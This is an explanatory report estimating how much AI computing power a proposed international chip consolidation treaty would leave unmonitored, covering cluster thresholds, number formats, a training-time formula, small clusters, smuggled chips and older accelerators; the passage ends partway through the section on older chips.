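# How much AI computing power a chip consolidation agreement would leave outside, and how long it would take to train a dangerous model on it

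## What a chip consolidation agreement would leave outside, and the formula for estimating its use

A chip consolidation agreement is a proposed type of international AI treaty. Its parties would move the specialized chips that train AI models into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. This is meant to stop any state or company from training a dangerous model in secret. No such treaty is in force, but research organizations have published drafts. The most detailed draft would not require owners to declare their chips if they have less than a set quantity.

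A chip consolidation agreement would leave a good deal of hardware outside the monitored facilities. Owners would keep their gaming computers, phones, university servers and some ageing data-center chips, and some chips that should have gone to the facilities would never arrive. The remainder is all the computing power outside the facilities that could be used for AI training. Its importance depends on how long someone would need to train a dangerous model with it. Three months would mean a serious gap in the treaty, while forty years would be long enough that the drafters would not need to worry about hardware like gaming computers.

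### Why the proposals start from chips

Chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which can be copied almost for free, or researchers, who can change employers, because chips are physical objects that have to be made, sold and plugged in. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a United Nations scientific advisory board, argues for verifying computing power because frontier models need it, outsiders can detect it, and very few firms make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

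The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that relies on the same bottleneck. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, but concedes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

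This argument is much stronger for chips not yet made than for those already sold. A treaty could in principle monitor only new production and wait until the old stock is a negligible share of the total. Scher and colleagues reject that option, arguing that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall when the rest of the world buys more. Percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk, since even one percent of the world's AI chips may be enough for a large training run.

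### The MIRI agreement

Under the draft, which dates from November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The drafters think that could take decades.

The treaty limits training runs by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many such models are already public and cannot be recalled. Whether 10^24 is the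 right threshold for danger is open to dispute, though the drafters call it conservative.

The hardware rules make this a consolidation regime, an agreement under which AI chips above a set quantity must sit in declared, monitored facilities. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (the H100 is Nvidia's 2022 data-center chip) and bring it under monitoring. Owners would keep their property. Large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

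Whether the chips in the facilities run under supervision or are switched off matters a great deal to their owners, but it hardly affects how much computing power remains outside the agreement, because the calculation excludes those chips either way. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged that the technical tools for checking workloads are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down.

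### Why 16

The number is somewhat arbitrary, but Scher and colleagues had several constraints to satisfy. They wanted the largest unmonitored cluster to be too slow for forbidden training. On assumptions they describe as "realistic but optimistic", sixteen H100s running without a break would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts.

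MIRI also wanted to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI compares that number of chips to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

The difficulty of enforcement limited how low the drafters set the threshold. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The threshold of 16 chips is well inside the range where they expect finding every cluster to be hard, but they still leave open lowering it to 8 later.

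The two-year figure is for one cluster working alone. Two such clusters cooperating without any loss of efficiency would need one year, and two hundred would need less than four days. No limit on the size of a single cluster can address this cooperation, so the drafters had to address it in the definition of a cluster.

### What counts as one cluster

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The bandwidth threshold excludes household internet connections, which are slower.

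Under the clause about workloads, chips joined for a single training run count as one cluster. Two universities on different continents may each keep a cluster just below the limit, but if they join their chips for a training run, they have one covered cluster of nearly 32 H100-equivalents and are both in breach. Owners may therefore keep the lawful remainder, meaning the exempt devices and small clusters, and use them separately, but they may not pool them into a covered cluster. Any estimate of how fast the remainder could train a dangerous model is an estimate of what a violator could do.

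MIRI tightened the definition in April 2026. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that MIRI had found that small clusters linked over a network could exceed the training limit. The amendment adds a second test, on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. A cluster with more than 1,280 GB (16 times the 80 GB of one H100) now counts as covered even if its speed is below the existing limit. The change can only shrink the lawful remainder, by bringing in clusters whose chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

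The draft has no blanket exemption for consumer hardware. Its definition of AI chips can include devices that weren't designed for AI if someone could repurpose them effectively. A gaming card stays outside the agreement because its owner has only one or two. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so about 50 to 160 such machines in one building would make a covered cluster. Read literally, the draft would cover some internet cafés. An agreement that exempted consumer devices outright would leave more computing power lawfully outside.

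### How Plan A differs

The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released in July 2026 and calls Plan A. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Chips go into licensed data centers that each side can audit, much as in MIRI's draft, but training continues there under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives the planners' estimate that the two governments could locate all but about 1.5 percent of existing chips. Consumers would need no license for a phone or laptop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, consumer chips would be limited, or redesigned to be useless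 for training, only if world output were on course to roughly double. The chips left outside would have to stay harmless for perhaps decades under MIRI's halt, while the Plan A story has eleven years between the deal and superintelligence.

### Speeds and number formats

FLOP counts the operations a chip performs, while FLOP/s is its speed, the number of operations it performs each second. The two are easily confused. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Manufacturers usually quote speeds in TFLOP/s, trillions of operations per second.

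A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each value. Halving the bits makes each value less precise and usually about doubles the operations per second. An H100 peaks at about 990 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format and about 1,979 TFLOP/s in an 8-bit one.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents, or H100e, is its peak speed divided by the peak speed of one H100, with both measured in a stated number format. Scher and colleagues use the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 TFLOP/s. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, the research institute Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the large designers have sold. It uses 8-bit speeds, on the grounds that major labs now train in 8-bit formats. For most chips the choice doesn't change the number of H100e, because a chip half as fast as an H100 in one format is usually half as fast in the other.

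The trouble starts when someone turns H100e back into operations per second. A million H100e is 9.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.98 × 10^21 at 8 bits. The MIRI draft contains both conventions. Its cluster definition gives 16 H100s a capacity of 15,840 TFLOP/s, which is the 16-bit figure, while its training times of 7.3 days and two years rest on 8-bit speed. A reader who took the capacity from the definition and tried to reproduce the times would be off by a factor of two:

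| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s at 8-bit speed | 16 H100s at 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Cap on further training of pre-treaty models | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

Both columns assume that the chips achieve half their peak speed, and each is correct for its format. The 8-bit column is the relevant one for a violator who wants to train quickly. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so training in 8-bit reaches each threshold in half the time.

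The same problem appears in an analysis by IFP, an American think tank, of chip exports to China. One of its comparisons of computing power ranges from 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on whether it uses 4-bit or 8-bit speeds.

Converting H100e to training speed at 1,979 TFLOP/s can overstate what older chips can do. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, has fast 8-bit arithmetic only for whole numbers, and developers generally train on it in 16 bits. Its H100e rating is the same whether it is based on 8-bit or 16-bit speed, but multiplying that rating by 1,979 TFLOP/s gives twice the chip's real training speed.

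Peak speed is also a figure from a specification sheet. Real training runs fall short of it because chips wait for data and for each other, and some fail. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. The table uses MIRI's figure of 50 percent, which is somewhat high.

### The formula

With the units settled, the training time follows from one division:

time = target compute / (remainder in H100e × speed of one H100 × utilization × pooling efficiency × enrollment share)

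Target compute is the number of FLOP assumed necessary to train a dangerous model. The terms in the denominator multiply to give a speed in FLOP/s, so the result is in seconds.

Pooling efficiency is the amount of useful training that machines linked over the internet achieve, as a share of what the same machines would achieve in one data center. Enrollment share is the fraction of the computing power outside the agreement that one organizer could bring into a single training run. Enrollment share may well be the most important input and the hardest to estimate, since no one could commandeer every gaming computer in the world.

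Some round numbers, picked only to show the arithmetic: take a remainder of one million H100e at 8-bit speed, with 40 percent utilization, 50 percent pooling efficiency and an enrollment share of 1 percent. The usable speed is

1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

A target of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 292 days. Using the 16-bit speed by mistake doubles the estimate to about 585 days.

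Because the formula is a chain of multiplications, errors in its inputs multiply too. Five of the six inputs are uncertain (all but the speed of an H100). Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In the worst case, all five errors would push the answer the same way. It would then be off by a factor of 2^5, or 32, and the longest possible time would be about a thousand times the shortest. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. They then combine as the square root of the sum of squares on a logarithmic scale, which gives a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, either way. That is still too uncertain to justify giving a single number of months.

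Utilization and pooling efficiency both describe lost speed, so it is easy to count the same loss twice. Time that machines lose to slow links between sites belongs only in pooling efficiency. The inputs also differ between types of hardware, since a phone and an H100 will have different utilization and an organizer will enroll a different share of each. When types are mixed, the right procedure is to calculate a usable speed for each type, add the speeds, and divide once at the end.

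The formula describes one run on a fixed stock of chips with fixed methods. It leaves out the experiments a developer would want to do first. Chips also wear out, which lengthens the training time, and algorithmic progress (better methods that lower the FLOP needed to reach a given capability) shortens it. MIRI's draft is meant to limit some of this progress by restricting research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover research into distributed training, which would otherwise raise pooling efficiency.

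### Four kinds of hardware in the remainder

Small clusters are sets of recent AI chips at or below the limit, in places such as university labs and small companies. The MIRI draft does not require owners to register them, but parties would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues defend this limited oversight by saying they do not expect many chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are recorded. This expectation is plausible, but an estimate of the computing power left outside the agreement needs a figure for those unaccounted-for chips.

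Older accelerators are data-center chips from earlier generations. MIRI's rule has no exemption for age, so a large hall full of them would be monitored, and only those in small sets could legally stay outside. An agreement that exempted old models by name would leave out far more. Older chips need a separate estimate partly because records of them are incomplete. Epoch AI starts its counts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and it does not explicitly subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates could also be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

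Consumer devices are graphics cards, computers and phones. Epoch AI's figures cover dedicated AI accelerators, so figures for consumer devices have to come from other data. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that American export controls largely exempt consumer graphics cards, although some of them suit compute-intensive work and could substitute for data-center chips.

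Missing chips are those that owners should have declared and that the authorities did not find. Their number can't be worked out from the law, because it depends on how well the search goes and how hard a government tries to defeat it. Missing chips may also sit together in one place, and they would then lose much less computing power to slow links than if they were scattered among thousands of owners.

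These categories overlap, so the same chip can be counted twice. An A100 in a university's small server, for example, is both an older accelerator and part of a small cluster. It could appear in one estimate based on past A100 sales and in another based on a survey of university labs. The simplest way to avoid this is to assign chips to categories in a fixed order. A missing chip counts as missing, whatever its age. Of the remaining data-center chips, old ones count as older accelerators wherever they are, and the figure for small clusters includes only recent chips.

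## AI chips in small clusters and chips that go missing

Small clusters and missing chips are both part of the world's stock of dedicated AI chips, whose size researchers know to within a factor of about 1.5. They know much less about how that stock is divided between large and small owners, because nobody has taken a census of small clusters. The best available method is to subtract the large owners' chips from the total and estimate how many of the rest could be in small clusters.

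### How many AI chips exist

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, but Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips sold. For each quarter, it splits Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, based on the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. About 80 percent came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory), at an average price near $28,000, which works out to 2.9 million chips. Epoch's quarterly figures for 2024, which split the revenue more finely, add up to 2.7 million.

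Evidence on the other makers is weaker. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not say how many it has, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

The stated error of about 1.5-fold looks reasonable for Nvidia, because Epoch's estimates are close to independent figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million for the same period. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch's to 10.7 million, a gap of about 8 percent.

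Besides gaming cards and chips sold before 2022, Epoch leaves out chips for self-driving cars and chips from some smaller makers. It also has no separate entry for the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-center card, so its calculation counts L40 revenue as extra H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, which would add 65,000 to 100,000 nonexistent H100s to Epoch's data. This hardly affects the world total, but it matters more for small clusters, where buyers are more likely to choose a cheaper card.

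In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) raised this to about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times the stock of a year earlier. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, since buyers need weeks or months to install new chips. The 20 million figure is the right one for a treaty, because chips in warehouses can also go missing.

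The stock has grown a great deal since then. Voronoi's data graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows shipments that add up to 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the year's shipments would be about 33 million H100e and the total stock would reach 53 million.

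TPU sales are a partial check on this projection. Voronoi's figure for Google is 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which would grow to 1.94 million three quarters later at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. But that was double the second quarter's shipments, which were therefore well below the trend. Nvidia may also have been in a lull between chip generations. The projection, which assumes smooth growth, is therefore probably a little high, and 50 million H100e is a sensible round number for the end of 2026.

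### What fits under the limit

The number of chips that a limit of 16 H100e allows depends on the chip model. The size of a standard server also matters, because most owners buy AI chips already built into servers.

H100s usually come eight to a server, and two such servers are exactly at MIRI's limit. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Under the memory test that MIRI added in April 2026, an owner could keep one eight-chip H200 server but not two.

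Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72. One rack counts as about 180 H100e, eleven times the limit. Even a standalone server with eight Blackwell chips counts as about 18 H100e, which is still over the limit, so its owner would have to declare it.

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, shows why the memory test was needed. Epoch AI rates it at 0.15 H100e, so a limit on speed alone would let one owner keep 107 of them. Because each H20 has 96 GB of memory, the memory test cuts that number to 13.

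By October 2025, Blackwell chips made up about 60 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell computing power that Nvidia had sold outside China, and their share has risen since. Most new computing power therefore comes in units too large to stay outside the agreement. Small clusters consist mainly of Hopper chips, along with slower Chinese chips and Blackwell chips that people buy one or two at a time.

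### Who owns the rest

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies put their chips in large data centers, so nearly all of that computing power would go into monitored facilities.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data also covers some smaller owners. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100e. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000, and Tesla reported 120,000. Chinese owners had roughly 1.2 million that they bought legally or that Chinese firms made. Subtracting all of these from the world total gives the amount that could be in small clusters:

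| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| World stock | 20.0 |
| Five largest owners | 14.2 |
| Chinese owners, legal imports and domestic chips | 1.2 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Tesla | 0.12 |
| Left over | 3.1 |
| Smuggled to China (Epoch's median) | 0.66 |
| Left over after smuggling | 2.4 |

Another way of estimating this gives nearly the same figure. Epoch could not find a listed owner for roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, which together account for a little over 60 percent of the world total. The quarter without a listed owner amounts to just over three million H100e.

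Most of the 2.4 million is probably not in small clusters either. Epoch thinks that neoclouds, the dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the unlisted Nvidia hardware. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those fifteen should have less than 850,000 H100e in total. Nvidia also says that 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build up another country's AI capacity. That share would correspond to about 1.3 million H100e.

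If these two groups did not overlap, they would account for all but about 0.2 million of the 2.4 million H100e. But many sovereign AI projects belong to neoclouds, and if the overlap were complete, about 1.1 million would be left. Universities, hospitals, government laboratories and ordinary companies outside China therefore own between about 0.2 and 1.1 million H100e. The lower figure comes from subtracting several uncertain numbers from each other, so its error could easily be as large as the figure itself. Many of these owners have hundreds or thousands of chips. Apple, for example, reportedly bought whole Blackwell racks.

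### Why lists of known clusters do not settle it

A list of the world's AI clusters by size would give a better estimate than subtraction. The closest is the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but it covers only 10 to 20 percent of capacity and omits systems that had less than 1 percent of the leading system's speed when they started operating. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site reached 200,000 H100e in February 2025, so a new system then needed about 2,000 H100e to be included, which is 125 times MIRI's limit.

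Public lists miss many large clusters, so the other 80 to 90 percent is not necessarily in small ones. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that Epoch's separate database of big data centers covers 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100e in operation at the end of March 2026. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) counts 460,904 Hopper chips in known deployments, about a tenth of those Nvidia has sold. Five companies own 71 percent of the total, so most of the chips absent from these lists must belong to them.

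Sales data are not much help in counting the chips in small clusters. Nvidia does not break down its revenue by order size, and it often doesn't sell to the final owner. According to one 2023 article, servers that Nvidia built itself made up about 20 percent of its data-center revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the rest. Nvidia's data-center figures exclude workstation cards, so Epoch's total does too.

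Reporting on China's gray market gives some idea of how many chips smaller customers buy. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and the Wall Street Journal found that many sellers had dozens of chips. Among the smallest cases that Epoch collected, one involved six chips and another involved 60. Gray-market buyers aren't typical, but these reports are at least consistent with most computing power being in sets larger than 16.

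### Low, middle and high cases

Chinese universities and companies can have small clusters too, so the legal Chinese stock of 1.2 million H100e should be added to the 2.4 million left over elsewhere. The total that could conceivably be in small clusters is then 3.6 million H100e. Reasonable guesses are that 1, 5 or 15 percent of this total is in small clusters, which would be 36,000, 180,000 or 540,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

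These shares are judgments, but server counts and prices give a rough check on them. The middle case is equivalent to 22,500 servers with eight H100s each, which seems plausible for all the world's university departments, hospitals and mid-sized firms combined. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, those servers would have cost about $5.6 billion, or under 2 percent of the $309 billion that Nvidia's data-center division took in between early 2022 and October 2025. The high case needs 67,500 servers, costing about $17 billion. That is hard to rule out, but very small buyers would have to be a much bigger market than anyone reports. The low case needs only 4,500 servers, and the true number is unlikely to be smaller.

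The type of hardware also limits how much computing power small clusters could hold. Hopper chips were roughly a third of all the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025. If the unlisted owners outside China have the same mix, they have about 800,000 H100e of Hopper chips. Their small clusters can't add up to much more than that, whoever we assume the owners are.

Changing the threshold changes these numbers less than proportionally. If the treaty lowered it from 16 H100e to 8, an owner could still keep a single eight-chip H100 server, and the treaty would newly cover only owners with more than that. Raising the threshold to 100 would have a larger effect, because an owner could then keep twelve of those servers, or five eight-chip Blackwell servers. A 72-chip Blackwell rack would still be over the limit.

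A simple way to model this is to let the computing power below the threshold grow with the square root of the threshold. Halving the threshold then removes 29 percent, and raising it from 16 to 100 multiplies the amount by 2.5:

| Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100e | 25,000 | 127,000 | 382,000 |
| 16 H100e | 36,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 |
| 100 H100e | 90,000 | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |

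The square root is a compromise. If the amount grew in proportion to the threshold, the high case at 100 H100e would take up 94 percent of the 3.6 million and leave almost nothing for the neoclouds. If it did not grow at all, nobody would own a cluster between 16 and 100 H100e, and the gray-market orders make that very unlikely. In any event, the difference between the low and high cases is much larger than the effect of moving the threshold.

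These figures are for the end of 2025. By the end of 2026 the world stock is about 2.5 times as large, but the small clusters have probably grown more slowly, since most of the new chips come in racks. The middle case would be between 180,000 H100e, if the small clusters had not grown at all, and 450,000, if they had kept pace. About 300,000 is a fair middle estimate for the end of 2026, with a low case of 36,000 and a high case of 1.35 million. Even the high case is under 3 percent of the world stock.

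### How many chips a search would miss

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent missing. If inspectors found every chip belonging to the five largest owners, they could reach 98.5 percent even if they missed about 5 percent of everyone else's. Epoch's customs-based estimates, released in October 2026, place 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so the two governments would be searching their own territory for most of it. The other 18 percent is in third countries, where the search would depend on local cooperation.

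Plan A also assumes a covert stock of about 500,000 H100e. This matches a 1.5 percent gap only if the world has about 33 million H100e, the total for mid-2026 in the projection above. But Plan A sets the deal in 2029. If each year continued to add 2.5 times as much capacity as the year before, the world would have more than 300 million H100e by the end of 2028, and 1.5 percent of that would be about 5 million. To limit the covert stock to 500,000, governments would have to trace more than 99.8 percent of the total.

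Growth may well slow before then. Epoch notes that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and is not guaranteed to keep rising quickly after 2026. Still, assuming that a certain percentage of chips can be traced gives a different estimate of missing chips than assuming that a fixed number are hidden, and the gap between the two estimates grows every year that a treaty is delayed.

### The evidence from smuggling

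The best data on AI chips that have evaded government controls come from American export restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved 660,000 H100e to China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of China's total.

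Epoch based this range on two estimates of the same quantity. For the export-side estimate, it collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, together involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had far fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

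The researchers therefore lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. A rough calculation shows how this works. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro hardware, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest leaves about 190,000 H100e. If reports are 80 percent accurate, that falls to about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 600,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median export-side estimate of 530,000.

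The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is also its least well-supported number. Epoch's median of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10 to 80 percent. The same 150,000 H100e detected would imply 1.5 million smuggled at a 10 percent detection rate and about 190,000 at 80 percent.

On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 75 vendors and about 1,560 chips per vendor, or about 118,000 chips in total. The researchers then allowed for chips that bypass the vendors and widened the ranges for 2025. The median estimate from this side is 700,000 H100e through 2025. They combined it with the estimate from the export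 side, which they gave more weight because its cases have specific quantities.

Other estimates are close, but they provide limited confirmation because they are not independent. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch's vendor model also follows Grunewald and Fist, so an error in their assumptions about vendors would affect all three estimates.

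Trade records are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 190,000 H100e of Blackwell chips. It covers only one route, and the value of the servers includes more than chips, so the figure supports the lower half of Epoch's range but doesn't rule out the upper half. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its tally of smuggled chips is almost certainly too low.

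### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide

Smugglers hide chips from the American government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and vendors advertise them. If China joined a treaty and wanted to enforce it, its authorities could probably find many of these chips. The smuggling estimate would then overstate the number of missing chips.

The estimate could also be much too low. Smugglers have to move chips between countries, while a government that wanted to cheat could start with chips already on its own soil, including legal imports and domestically produced chips as well as smuggled ones. In China, those came to about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly twice the median estimate for smuggled chips. The United States has far more within its borders, but private companies own most of it, and many employees would know if some disappeared.

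Smugglers would also have different motives under a treaty. Today they respond to prices and to changes in the export rules. According to Epoch, their sales rose while the United States was blocking the H20 and may have eased afterwards. A treaty would remove the legal alternative everywhere at once, which would raise the price of undeclared chips, but it would also give investigators in many countries a reason to look for them. Nobody has data on which effect would be stronger.

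The estimates are still useful for setting a scale. At the end of 2025, the bottom of Epoch's smuggling range was about 1.5 percent of the world stock, the same as Plan A's untraced share. The top was 8 percent. A low case of 0.5 percent would require both governments to search in earnest and most third countries to help:

| Share of chips missing | End of 2025 (20 million H100e) | End of 2026 (50 million H100e) |
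|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.5 percent | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Middle: 1.5 percent | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| High: 8 percent | 1.6 million | 4 million |

The high case is doubtful for chips in use because they would need so much electricity. Epoch estimates that a large Blackwell site in Texas has about 860 H100e for each megawatt its computing equipment can draw. At that efficiency, the high case's four million H100e would need about 4.6 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all the data centers OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. The middle case would need about 0.9 gigawatts, which would still be hard to overlook if the chips were in one place. Chips in storage use no power, so this check cannot limit how many of them there might be.

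In the middle cases for the end of 2026, missing chips total 750,000 H100e and small clusters total 300,000. Lowering the treaty's threshold from 16 H100e to 8 would bring about 90,000 more H100e under the agreement, while raising the tracing rate from 98.5 to 99 percent would add 250,000.

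## Older data-center accelerators still in use

The estimates of small clusters and missing chips use sales data that begin in 2022. By then, Nvidia had already released several AI chips for data centers, including the P100 (2016), the V100 (2017), the cheaper T4 (2018) and the A100 (2020). Google had installed several generations of TPUs, and Huawei had launched its first Ascend 910. Many of these chips still work, so treaty drafters have to decide how to handle them.

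### How old chips compare with an H100

The manufacturers' specifications give these conversions:

| Chip | Launch | Memory (GB) | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of an H100's 16-bit speed | Share of an H100's 8-bit training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 16 | 21 | 2% | 1% |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 | 125 | 13% | 6% |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 16 | 65 | 7% | 3% |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 32 | 123 | 12% | 6% |
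| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 32 | 256 | 26% | 13% |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 | 312 | 32% | 16% |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 32 | 275 | 28% | 14% |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 100% | 100% |

The older chips look worse in the last column because none of them has an 8-bit floating-point mode, so they have to train in 16 bits. H100e ratings don't always show this. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table rates an A100 at 0.32 H100e even on 8-bit speed, because it counts 8-bit integer operations. Google's TPU v4 runs no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so it rates 0.28 H100e at 16 bits but 0.14 at 8. The H100e figures for old chips below all use 16-bit speed, so one H100e equals 989 TFLOP/s.

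Accelerator memory has grown much more slowly than speed. An H100 is 47 times as fast as a P100 but has only five times the memory. The version of the A100 with more memory has as much as an H100 but only a third of the speed. Old chips can therefore hold a larger share of a big model than their speed would suggest.

### How many Nvidia sold

Nvidia's data-center revenue puts an upper limit on how many of these chips exist. According to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia reports record Q4, FY21 revenue on strong data center growth*, that revenue rose 58 percent to $10.61 billion in the year that ended in January 2022 (Nvidia's fiscal 2022), from about $6.7 billion the year before. Game Industry Library (2021), summarizing Nvidia's annual filing, reports 124 percent growth for that earlier year, so revenue in the year to January 2020 was about $3.0 billion. The three years' combined revenue is less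 than Nvidia's data-center division took in during an average quarter of fiscal 2025.

Some of this money paid for networking equipment. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in April 2020, and Mellanox contributed 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2021. Total revenue that year was $16.7 billion, according to NVIDIA's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), so about $5.0 billion of the data-center figure came from the rest of the data-center business.

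To convert revenue into a number of A100s, Epoch AI uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000 and assumes that computing hardware brought in about 75 percent of data-center revenue in 2022. If that share also held a year earlier, and A100s made up 70 percent of hardware revenue at $12,000 each, Nvidia sold about 460,000 of them in the year to January 2022. If A100s also made up a third of the previous year's $5.0 billion, that adds 140,000, for a total of 600,000 before the sales data begin. The 70 percent and one-third shares are guesses.

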